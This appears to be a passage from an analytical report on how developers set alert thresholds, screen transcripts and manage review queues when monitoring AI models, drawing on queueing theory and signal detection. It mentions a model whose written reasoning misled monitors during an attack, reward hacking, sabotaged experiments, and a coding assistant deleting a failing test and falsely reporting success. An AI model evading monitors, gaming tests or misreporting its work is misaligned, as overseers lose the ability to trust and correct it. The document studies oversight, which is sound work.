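P(x | serious) / P(x | harmless) > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FP / C_miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio. P(x | serious) is the probability that a serious transcript gets the score x, and P(x | harmless) is the same probability for a harmless one. If 30% of serious transcripts get a certain score and 0.1% of harmless ones do, the ratio for that score is 300. On the right, p is the base rate, so (1 − p) / p is the number of harmless transcripts for each serious one. C_FP is the loss from a false positive, mainly the reviewer's time, and C_miss is the loss from a miss, which is the harm the organisation could have prevented by catching the case.

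The rule follows from Bayes' rule in two steps. First, the odds that a transcript is serious are p / (1 − p) before the monitor runs, and we multiply them by the score's likelihood ratio once it has run. Second, we compare expected losses. Ignoring the transcript has an expected loss of C_miss times the probability that it is serious, and flagging it has an expected loss of C_FP times the probability that it is harmless. A flag is worthwhile when the first loss is larger, and rearranging that condition gives the formula.

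Suppose a review costs $20, a miss costs $1 million, and one case in a million is serious. The threshold is then about 1,000,000 × (20 / 1,000,000), or 20, so the developer should flag any transcript whose score is more than 20 times as common among serious cases as among harmless ones. A transcript right at the threshold has about a one in 50,000 chance of being serious. This is the break-even point because 50,000 reviews at $20 each cost as much as one miss.

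The same reasoning applies to the choice between the loose and strict settings. The loose setting costs $180,000 more in reviews and finds 1.5 more cases, so it is worth using whenever a missed case costs more than $120,000.

Developers make this trade-off even if they never estimate how much harm a miss would do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose thresholds that minimised a weighted combination of false-positive and miss rates, and gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic. That is reasonable for a monitor that can interrupt a customer's legitimate request. Those weights would be wrong for an internal monitor, where a false positive takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss could mean that nobody notices a model attacking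 another company.

### When reviewers cannot read every flag

The cost rule assumes that the developer can always buy another review for $20. In practice it has a certain number of trained people this month. Let K be the number of flags they can read. The expected number of flags must not exceed it:

N × (p × s + (1 − p) × r) ≤ K

Raising the threshold lowers both s and r, so it is the quickest way to reduce the left side. If K is large enough, the constraint has no effect and the cost rule sets the threshold. Otherwise the threshold has to be higher than the cost rule would set it.

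Suppose the developer's reviewers can read 2,000 flags from the batch of 10 million. If a miss costs $1 million, the developer would prefer the loose setting, but it produces about 10,000 flags. The strict setting produces about 1,000, so the reviewers can read about 1,000 more. If they pick those at random from the flags that only the loose setting raises, they can expect to find 0.17 more serious cases, for a total of about 8.2.

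Leaving the monitor on the loose setting would be far worse. If the reviewers read a random 2,000 of its 10,000 flags, they can expect to see 1.9 of the serious cases, fewer than a quarter as many as the same staff would catch with the strict setting. This estimate assumes that reviewers stay equally careful, but their accuracy tends to fall under load.

Once reviewer capacity is the limit, the cost of a miss no longer affects the threshold. Reviewers should read the 2,000 most suspicious transcripts whether a miss costs $1 million or $1 billion. The cost of a miss does determine how much extra capacity is worth. In this example, one more review has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of finding a serious case. If a miss costs $1 million, that review is worth about $167 on average and costs $20. Economists call the $147 difference the shadow price of the constraint. As long as it is positive, the developer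 would save money on average by paying for more reviews.

Computer security has long had this problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

### Screening in two stages

A developer can also put a second check between the monitor and the reviewers. A filter that uses little compute screens everything and passes on anything remotely suspicious, and a slower check that uses more compute examines only what the filter passed on. If their errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities, and the same holds for the false-positive rate.

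The loose setting can serve as a first filter, passing on 9.5 serious transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a stronger AI model then reads these and flags 90% of the serious transcripts and 5% of the harmless ones, the reviewers receive about 8.6 serious cases and 500 false positives. The strict setting alone gave them 8 serious cases and 1,000 false positives, so the two-stage system finds slightly more serious cases with about half the human work. However, the stronger model has to read about 10,000 transcripts, and precision is still below 2%.

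Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, turned to two-stage screening after a tool for attacking AI models reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that the tool's scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. For scorers of this kind, Noumi and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, with 5% of attacks actually succeeding. Out of 1,000 attempts, the scorer flags 330, of which 45 are real, for a precision of 14%. Adding an independent judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% leaves about 38 real successes and 29 false ones, which raises precision to 57%. But the two stages together miss 12 of the 50 real successes, compared with five for the scorer alone.

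Kramár and colleagues used an activation probe as their first filter. This is a small program that reads a model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that similar probes can detect reward hacking in real time, so the method also applies beyond misuse by customers.

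Each additional stage of triage can screen out some serious cases by mistake. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If every case had to pass through all four, and each layer independently forwarded 95% of the serious cases it received, about 81% of them would reach a person. The early stages therefore need very high sensitivity, even if they let through many harmless cases.

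The arithmetic also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. Noumi and colleagues model a second stage that sometimes repeats the first one's errors. If the stronger model in the 10-million-transcript example repeated half of the filter's false positives, reviewers would receive about 5,250 false positives instead of 500. If it repeated all of them, the second stage would remove none of them.

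Shared blind spots are more dangerous for serious cases, because the second stage never checks what the filter dropped. A developer might try to guard against this by running both monitors on every transcript and sending reviewers anything either one flags. If the monitors miss 5% and 10% of serious cases independently, together they miss only one in 200. But if the weaker monitor misses everything the stronger one misses, the pair still misses one in 20. The weaker monitor then adds false positives without catching any more serious cases, and a developer who assumes the misses are independent will trust the pair too much.

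AI monitors' errors may overlap with those of the models they watch. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share training data and habits of reasoning with the models being monitored. Even models from different companies can agree on wrong answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, used one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. On a small set of deliberately difficult cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25. If their errors had been independent, they should have been right in about 91% of the cases where they agreed. They agreed in 23 cases and were right in 18 of them, or 78%. The sample is too small and selective to give a general error rate, but it doesn't support treating agreement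 between two AI judges as confirmation.

A monitor is more likely to catch what another misses if the two are of different kinds. The monitors misled by Mythos 5's written reasoning would have missed its attack, but Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers it built for another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the attack.

Some cases may never be judged because the monitor crashes, receives only part of a transcript or hits another provider's content filter. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record such cases as negative, and argue that this happens most with responses in which an attack is working. If a monitor with 95% sensitivity fails to read 20% of serious transcripts and 2% of harmless ones, its real sensitivity falls to 76%. The number of false positives barely changes, so nobody reading the queue would notice. Recording these cases as "not assessed" at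 least shows how many there are.

### Unknown base rates and drifting thresholds

Nobody knows the base rate of serious alignment failures. A developer cannot work it out from its alerts, because those include only the failures that its monitors can detect. It would have to read a random sample of transcripts. If the sample contains no serious cases, the developer can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below about three divided by the sample size. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would have to read about three million transcripts carefully and find no serious cases. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) identifies a similar difficulty in computer security, where calculating the cost of a detector may require an estimate of how often unknown attacks occur.

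The cost of a miss is at least as uncertain. A missed case could be anything from a model cheating on a coding exercise to a model sabotaging safety research. If the true cost is $100 million instead of $1 million, the likelihood ratio needed for a flag falls from 20 to 0.2, and the developer should flag even transcripts that look somewhat more innocent than average. Because the result depends so heavily on a guess, the rule cannot justify a precise threshold. It is more useful for working out what cost a developer's threshold implies. A developer that uses the strict setting when it could afford the loose one is behaving as if a miss costs less than $120,000, and its managers can say whether they believe that.

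These uncertainties matter less when reviewers' capacity sets the threshold, since they just take the cases with the highest scores. But the scores must still put cases in the right order, and the developer still has to decide how to divide reviewers' time among different kinds of failure. Axelsson acknowledged that treating every intrusion as the same kind of event was a simplification. A developer would do better to set a low threshold for signs of sabotage and a much higher one for minor rule-breaking than to use one threshold for both.

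Scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. The auditors in the sabotage study knew that half of the experiments were sabotaged. If an auditor's estimate of 54% was calibrated for that mix, the same evidence would imply a probability of only about 1.2% where 1% of experiments are sabotaged. A language model acting as a monitor also has to assume a base rate, and *RH-Detect*'s instructions do not specify one.

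The number of alerts also depends on which model is used as the monitor. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests the reliability of AI agents, four AI judges scored the same 2,272 trials, and the one based on OpenAI's Astra labelled far more of them suspicious than the other three did. A developer that switches its monitor to a newer model without changing the threshold may therefore send reviewers several times as many cases the next day, or far fewer.

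New kinds of failure are harder to notice. Axelsson reports that when researchers tested intrusion detectors on unfamiliar attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that this was partly because the tests had not varied the harmless traffic. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who judges a monitor by its alert queue, because the queue would look normal as missed incidents increased. Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem in probes trained on short prompts, which performed poorly on long ones. Redesigning the probes and training them on more varied data helped, but deliberate attempts to evade them remained a problem. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, the combination its models encountered in the incidents.

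A threshold can also go out of date because ordinary behaviour changes. Suppose a new model uses the internet more often, and the false-positive rate on the strict setting rises from 0.01% to 0.03%. Reviewers now receive 3,000 flags instead of 1,000. If the developer raises the threshold to get back to 1,000, it misses more of the serious cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

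Axelsson also expected the base rate to fall over time, because faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionately more attacks. The same could happen with AI agents. If the number of transcripts grows tenfold and serious failures only double, the base rate falls by 80%, and a monitor of unchanged quality sends reviewers about five times as many false positives for each real case. But alignment failures could also grow faster than usage, since their causes lie partly in the models. A developer needs to audit current transcripts regularly to tell which is happening, because a test on old incidents only shows whether the threshold still catches those incidents.

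## How backlogs form and what the order of review changes

A team that can read 2,000 flags a month may still leave some unread for weeks, because flags arrive unevenly and some take far longer to judge than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates how long flags wait to how busy the reviewers are.

### Waiting time and utilisation

The arrival rate λ is the average number of reports that come in each day. The service rate μ is the average number that a reviewer finishes in a day of uninterrupted work. Dividing λ by μ gives the utilisation ρ, the share of the reviewer's time that the reports take up. In the simplest model, reports arrive at random and independently of one another, and one reviewer reads them in order of arrival. Most reviews are short and a few are long. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average wait before a review begins is

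W = ρ / (μ − λ)

Suppose the reviewer handles 10 reports a day.

| Arrivals a day | Utilisation | Mean wait (working days) | Average number waiting | Share waiting over 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.4 | 3 | under 0.01% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 | 18 | 8% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 | 98 | 60% |
| 11 | 110% | no limit | grows by 1 a day | rises towards 100% |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day adds 19% to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. A further 4% increase, to 9.9 a day, multiplies the wait by five again. A queue needs spare capacity to absorb bursts because the reviewer cannot save idle time from a quiet day for a busy one. The reviewer's spare time falls from a fifth at 8 arrivals a day to a hundredth at 9.9.

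If 11 reports arrive each day and reviewers can handle 10, the backlog keeps growing. After 100 working days, about 100 reports are waiting, and a new one waits about 10 days. A manager might not notice the rise in arrivals for some time, because the daily count varies randomly by about three in either direction. It takes about 40 working days of counts to distinguish an average of 9.5 arrivals from one of 10.5.

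Spare capacity also determines how long the backlog from a surge lasts. If this reviewer received the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent curl in one email, clearing them would take about 23 working days at the usual 8 arrivals a day and 90 at 9.5.

### Bursts and long investigations

In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that allows for more or less variation in arrivals and review times:

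W ≈ (ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ((c_a² + c_s²) / 2) × τ

Here τ is the average review time, 0.1 days for this reviewer. The term c_a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and c_s is the same ratio for review times. Both equal 1 in the simple model, so at 95% utilisation the formula gives 19 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.9 days, as before.

Automated alerts are likely to come in bursts, since one change to a model can set off the same monitor hundreds of times. If c_a is 2 instead of 1, the average wait at 95% utilisation rises to about 4.8 days with no increase in the number of alerts.

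Long investigations can cause longer delays. Suppose 99 of every 100 reports take 0.05 days (24 minutes of an eight-hour day) and the other is an alignment case that takes just over five days. The average review time is still 0.1 days and the reviewer is still busy 95% of the time, but c_s² is now about 25 and the average wait is about 24 days, because routine reports pile up behind the rare long case. Handing that case to a colleague would cut the wait for the others to about ten minutes, but would take up about half of the colleague's time.

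### Urgent and routine reports

Most intake teams do not read strictly in order of arrival. A common arrangement is non-preemptive priority, which KTH's *EP2200 Queueing theory and teletraffic systems* defines as finishing the case in hand even if a more important one arrives, then taking the most important case waiting. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the average wait for each class. With two classes the results are

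W_urgent = R / (1 − ρ₁)

W_routine = R / ((1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ))

where ρ₁ is the share of the reviewer's time that urgent reports take up, ρ is the utilisation from all reports together, and R is the average time that a new arrival must wait for the reviewer to finish the current case.

If 9.5 reports arrive a day and 5% are marked urgent, R is 0.095 days and ρ₁ is 0.0475, so urgent reports wait about 0.1 days and routine ones about 2.0. The average wait over all reports is still 1.9 days, because the priority rule adds no reviewing time and only shifts waiting from urgent reports to routine ones.

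A serious report misfiled as routine therefore waits about 20 times as long as one filed correctly. The ratio of the two waiting-time formulas is 1 / (1 − ρ), so it depends only on how busy the reviewer is. It is 5 at 80% utilisation and 100 at 99%. If triage recognises 80% of serious reports, the average wait across all serious reports is 0.48 days, and the misfiled 20% account for more than 80% of that waiting.

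Reviewing urgent reports first also makes overload harder to see. At 11 arrivals a day, urgent reports still wait only about 0.1 days, so a manager who tracks only urgent reports sees nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the routine backlog grows by one report a day. After a year of 250 working days, an urgent report newly misfiled as routine waits about 26 days.

Reviewing urgent reports first helps less when people or tools mark too many reports as urgent. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis of software flaws in which Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If this reviewer receives 9.5 reports a day, urgent reports wait about 0.19 days when 51.3% are marked urgent and about 0.73 days when 91.5% are. In the second case, the few routine reports wait more than 14 days.

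Spending five minutes on triage for each of 9.5 reports takes about 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, which would raise this reviewer's utilisation from 95% to about 105% unless the triage shortened later reviews. An intake team can lose more from careful triage than it gains if the same person also reviews the reports.

The rule against interruptions matters little when reviews are short, but it can delay urgent reports when some reviews are long. In the earlier case mix, where one report in 100 takes five days, urgent reports would wait about 1.3 days on average because some would arrive during a long investigation. Letting the reviewer interrupt the current case would cut the average wait to about half an hour. This assumes the reviewer can later resume exactly where they stopped, but someone halfway through a long transcript may have to reread much of it.

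### When another check is worth the delay

A reviewer can shorten the queue by checking each report less thoroughly, at the risk of more mistakes. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun analysed this choice for services such as medical diagnosis in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (2013). In their model, a person runs imperfect tests on each case, one at a time, while other cases wait. After each test, the person updates the probability that the case is of a given type, then either tests again or decides.

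The best policy is to keep testing while that probability lies within an interval and stop when it falls outside, where the person is sure enough to decide. The interval narrows as the queue grows and, under some further conditions, with each additional test.

An invented example shows why. In it, wrongly dismissing a serious report costs $10,000, and needlessly escalating a harmless one costs $1,000. Without more evidence, escalating a report breaks even when it has a 9.1% chance of being serious. The only other check available is optional, takes an hour, and is positive for 90% of serious reports and 10% of harmless ones. Each report in the queue costs $20 for every hour it waits.

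| Reports waiting | Dismiss at once | Make the check | Escalate at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.1% | 1.1% to 47% | above 47% |
| 20 | below 5.5% | 5.5% to 26% | above 26% |
| 40 | below 9.1% | never | above 9.1% |

The check is most valuable at 9.1%, where it reduces the expected loss by about $730. Once 37 reports are waiting, an hour's delay costs more than that. The calculation leaves out future reports and the option of checking more than once, both of which Alizamir and colleagues include.

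In their analysis, the base rate also affects the interval, but only when there is a queue. The interval is narrowest when the typical case is ambiguous from the start, presumably because the cases in the queue will then need a lot of testing too. The analysis also implies that a reviewer should sometimes decide against the test results. For example, a reviewer who starts from a very low base rate might get one worrying result and plan to check again, then find that the queue has grown so much that dismissing the report is better.

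That last result is uncomfortable for alignment reports, but it depends on how much a miss costs. If a wrong dismissal in the example costs $1 million instead of $10,000, the break-even probability falls from 9.1% to 0.1%. A reviewer with 40 reports waiting should escalate anything above 0.1% without a further check. This moves the work to the team that handles escalations, and if that team also has a queue, a needless escalation costs more than the $1,000 assumed here.

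People do not adjust this well by instinct. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested a model of this kind in a laboratory. Participants stopped checking too early when queues were short and gathering more information added little delay, and too late when queues were long. Their diagnoses were less accurate, and congestion was worse, than under the best policy. An intake team could make the same mistake in a quiet week if a reviewer closes a report after two attempts to reproduce a behaviour, despite having time for a fourth or fifth.

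### A simulation of four review policies

Reviewers who cannot read every report must choose which ones to leave. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an AI regulator facing this choice. They expected reports to outgrow what such regulators could review, partly because the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards had recorded about 20 cases a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023.

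The simulated regulator receives reports from the general user community, organised crowdsourcing such as public hacking contests, and experts. Each report has a review cost, a potential damage, and an "accessibility" between 0 and 1 for how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The simulation draws these values at random from distributions that differ by source.

| | Community | Crowdsourced | Expert |
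|---|---|---|---|
| Average reports a month (Poisson) | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Review cost: mean and standard deviation of its logarithm (log-normal) | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 0.6 | 3.0, 0.7 |
| Average review cost implied | 5.1 | 8.9 | 25.7 |
| Accessibility (beta parameters) | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| Average accessibility implied | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Potential damage (Pareto shape, scale) | 3, 100 | 2, 200 | 1.5, 500 |

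Expert reports make up only 12% of the reports but about 35% of the work because they are slow to review, and some describe enormous damage. A priority score can be calculated as log(1 + a × d), where a is accessibility and d is damage. The logarithm reduces the effect of extreme values.

Each run lasts 15 months. The regulator measures its workload for the first three, and its monthly capacity is then set at half the average. Utilisation is therefore 200%, so a backlog builds up whatever the regulator does. If it worked strictly in order of arrival from the start, after a year it would be reading six-month-old reports.

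Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each of four policies: first come, first served; random order; highest priority first; and a "diversity" policy that weighs priority against coverage of different kinds of risk. The last column below divides each policy's average damage by its average cost.

| Policy | Mean potential damage of processed reports | Mean review cost | Damage per unit of cost |
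|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

Reports reviewed under the priority policy were on average three times as damaging as those reviewed in order of arrival. They also took longer to review, so the same staff would get through about 23% fewer of them. This reduces the advantage over order of arrival to about 2.4 times per unit of reviewer effort. By that measure, the diversity policy is nearly as good as strict priority, and it spreads reviewers' attention over more kinds of risk.

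The averages are less precise than they look. A Pareto distribution with a shape of 2 or less has infinite variance, so a few extreme reports can move the mean. Under the priority policy, 90% of processed reports had potential damage below about 1,029, but the top 1% exceeded 6,212. Neither random order nor order of arrival depends on damage, so the gap between 205 and 181 may well be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between either figure and 559.

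As written, the priority policy picks the set of reports with the highest total score that fits within the month's capacity, so several minor reports can displace a serious one. An expert report with an accessibility of 0.3 and a damage of 5,000 scores about 7.3 and might cost 25 units to review. Five community reports with an accessibility of 0.7 and a damage of 100 would cost about the same in total, but they score about 4.3 each, or 21 together, so the policy would select them instead. The high average cost in the results suggests that the simulation took the highest-scoring reports first, but a regulator that followed the written definition could leave its most serious report unreviewed.

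### How neglect changes what people report

Cebrian and colleagues then let the policy affect future reports. Each source has an incentive level that rises when the regulator processes more than an expected share of its reports and falls when it processes less:

new incentive = old incentive × (1 + γ × (π − β))

Here π is the share of the source's reports that the regulator processed, β is the share that the source expected it to process, and γ controls how quickly people react. The simulation keeps the incentive between 0.5 and 1.5. With invented values of 0.1 for γ, 50% for β and 30% for π, the incentive falls by 2% a month and reaches 0.5 after about three years.

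Processing reports about one kind of risk also makes that risk rarer, assuming someone then fixes the problem, while neglected risks gradually become more common again. Under priority review, experts get more attention and report more, while community members and crowdsourcing participants lose interest. Security and alignment problems decline, and problems with user experience and content moderation return.

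A regulator in this loop could easily mistake a drop in community reports for a drop in community problems. Stanford HAI's account of researchers who email a developer and never hear back makes the loop plausible, but the simulation assumes the strength of the effect and does not measure it. The floor of 0.5 is also generous, since a person who has had no answer to three reports can stop reporting altogether.

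### The test on real conversations

To test the framework on real data, Cebrian and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. They took the 152,296 conversations identified as toxic and treated each as a report. Most of the values came from Detoxify, a program that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar content. Potential damage was a conversation's highest toxicity score multiplied by 500, and the sum of its scores determined the cost of review. Accessibility was the number of turns divided by ten, capped at 1.

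This test compared only the priority policy with order of arrival, and it ran until the regulator had cleared the whole backlog. The priority policy processed the more damaging and expensive conversations early, so cost and damage both fell over time, while order of arrival mixed these conversations with the rest throughout. On ToxicChat, a smaller set of 10,165 conversations, the average priority of processed reports was 0.63 under the priority policy and 0.57 in order of arrival.

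These results confirm that the sorting works on data with a realistic spread of scores, but they cannot show whether it finds the most harmful cases, because the policy sorts by a number derived from the same toxicity score that defines harm. That score might miss an alignment problem entirely. For example, a model's polite but false claim to have run a test would get a toxicity score near zero and go to the back of the queue.

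### Assumed severity and missing alignment reports

The larger simulation has a similar weakness, because its reviewer knows every report's accessibility and damage exactly, without any effort, before reading it. A real triage team has to estimate them from a short form, perhaps filled in by a reporter who does not realise what they have found. Errors are also far more serious at 200% utilisation. In the single-reviewer example an error caused a 20-fold delay, but here a serious report mistakenly given a low score may never be reviewed, because new reports with higher scores keep arriving.

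Cebrian and colleagues chose the parameters to resemble patterns in earlier studies and call for data from real supervisory bodies to refine them. The damage scales are 100, 200 and 500 in the paper's main text but 100, 150 and 250 in the supplement, which describes its figures as maximum-likelihood estimates, meaning values fitted to data. Halving the expert scale from 500 to 250 would weaken the priority policy's advantage, since experts supply most of the extreme cases.

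The simulation's most important assumption about alignment is that only experts report it. Alignment makes up 20% of expert reports in the text and 15% in the accompanying table, so at five expert reports a month, there is at most one alignment report a month. Discouraging community members therefore cannot reduce the number of alignment reports the regulator receives, and the finding that priority review suppresses alignment problems follows partly from this assumption.

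Real users encounter such behaviour. Someone whose coding assistant deleted a failing test and reported success would probably file it under user experience, one of the categories that return when the simulated regulator concentrates on expert reports. A regulator could guard against missing such reports by reserving some capacity to review a random sample of low-priority reports. The sample would also show how often triage misjudges severity, which cannot be learned from the simulation or a pure priority queue.

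### Repair as a second queue

Each case a reviewer confirms joins a second queue, for the engineers who can fix the problem. If reviewers confirm five flaws a week and engineers fix four, the repair backlog grows by one flaw a week, and faster review makes it grow faster.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's models to search for flaws in important software. Its public dashboard gives unusually detailed figures, tracking findings in open-source software from discovery to repair (Anthropic, 2026). The dashboard showed these counts on 2 November 2026.

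| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the same review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

At least 28,000 candidates had received neither an outside review nor a report to a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says many bugs its partners have confirmed remain unreported because capacity is limited.

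In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered a way around that stage through the scanning service that curl joined. The company had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Those maintainers learn of real flaws sooner, but they now have to check the reports as well as fix the flaws.

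Poireault also reports a lower count of fixes from the security firm VulnCheck, which examined the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. It found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Another 193 awaited disclosure, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Cornelißen explains that the dashboard's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every finding for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its analysis with an advertisement for its own product. The dashboard's figure is the better measure of repair, but it is still only 12% of the findings reported.

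The gap has widened since the spring. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched 97, according to the dashboard's figures quoted in a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported another 3,491 and maintainers patched another 532, which is more than six new reports for every patch. The number without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the same pace, patching those would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

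That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Some of the reports are mistaken or duplicates and need no patch. Maintainers had received many of the others only recently, and patches take time, so a low patch count can reflect delay as well as overload. Even if half of the outstanding reports needed no repair, the rest would take nearly two years.

Findings also lose value while they wait. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in November, and argues that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. The timing of ledger updates may explain part of the jump. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not update the ledger from May until the beginning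 of September, so a single batch can contain months of changes.

A sender can slow its reports to a pace that maintainers can handle. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says its teams consider both the severity of a finding and the number of reports a maintainer already has. This keeps the maintainer's queue short, but delayed findings wait at Anthropic, where the maintainer does not know about them.

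AI models can also write patches, but relying on them for the whole repair queue would be risky. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. These cases were deliberately difficult, and newer models may do better, but someone who knew the software still had to check the results, which creates another queue for skilled people.

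An alignment flaw can be slower still to repair, because the developer may have to retrain the model and then run it many times to see whether the behaviour has gone. Until then, the flaw keeps producing reports. Suppose 50 known flaws are awaiting repair and each causes one repeat alert every 50 working days. Together they add one alert a day, which raises arrivals for the reviewer in the first example from 9.5 a day to 10.5, and the backlog then keeps growing. Grouping the repeats would save much of the reviewer's time, provided the grouping software did not also hide a new problem that resembled an old one.

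## How false alarms and rare targets affect human attention

People who calculate review queues usually assume that a reviewer judges the hundredth report of the week as carefully as the first. "Fatigue", the common explanation when a reviewer dismisses a serious case after a long run of harmless ones, can refer to at least four effects with different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

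### Four effects behind one word

| Effect | What brings it on | What it predicts for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Watching continuously for something faint or brief | Misses increase during a session and fall after a break |
| Learned discounting | Experience of an unreliable alarm | Alerts from a distrusted monitor get a slower or shallower reading, even when the reviewer is rested |
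| Prevalence effect | Rarity of serious cases | The reviewer dismisses a larger share of the serious cases and escalates fewer harmless ones |
| Tiredness | Long hours or too little sleep | Judgements on every kind of case become slower or more routine late in a shift |

A break should help with the vigilance decrement and tiredness, but it does not make a monitor more accurate or serious cases more common. A rested reviewer could therefore still discount alerts and miss rare cases.

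Learned discounting and the prevalence effect are hard to separate in an alert queue because a monitor's precision is also the prevalence of serious cases among its alerts. In the earlier example of 10 million transcripts, one transcript in a million was serious. The reviewer sees only the alerts, though, and gets used to the rate of serious cases among them, which was about one in 126 at the strict setting.

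Hospital staff mostly use "alarm fatigue" to mean learned discounting, though they often include the other effects. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is no consensus on how to measure alarm fatigue.

### Watching for a long time

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a test that imitated the work of radar operators. People watched a pointer step around a blank clock face and had to respond to occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps as the session went on.

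The double jump in Mackworth's test is over in a moment, so a watcher whose attention lapses can't go back and look for it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments used brief signals like this, whereas a radiologist examines an image that stays in view until they move on. A finished transcript also stays in view, but someone who supervises an AI agent live, and has to notice one bad command before it scrolls past, has a task closer to Mackworth's.

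### Missing rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people give up each search sooner after many correct "no" answers.

These figures come from Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 follow-up, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and food in 1,400 blurred grey images. Half of them could not change their answers, and this group's results replicated the effect. The last two columns below were calculated from the group's average results using signal detection theory.

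| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False positives | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2, where H is the share of tools that people found, F is the false-positive rate, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means people can tell tools from other objects more easily, and a higher c means they need more evidence before they say a tool is there.

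By this calculation, people could recognise tools just as well when tools were rare, but they required stronger evidence before reporting one. The likelihood ratio they required, the same measure used for alert thresholds, rose from about 9 to about 168, meaning the evidence had to be about 168 times as common with a tool as without one. That is a 19-fold increase, while the odds against a tool increased 49-fold, so someone trying only to minimise errors should have become even more reluctant to report one. The shift is harmful when a miss is much worse than a false positive, as it is in baggage screening and AI safety.

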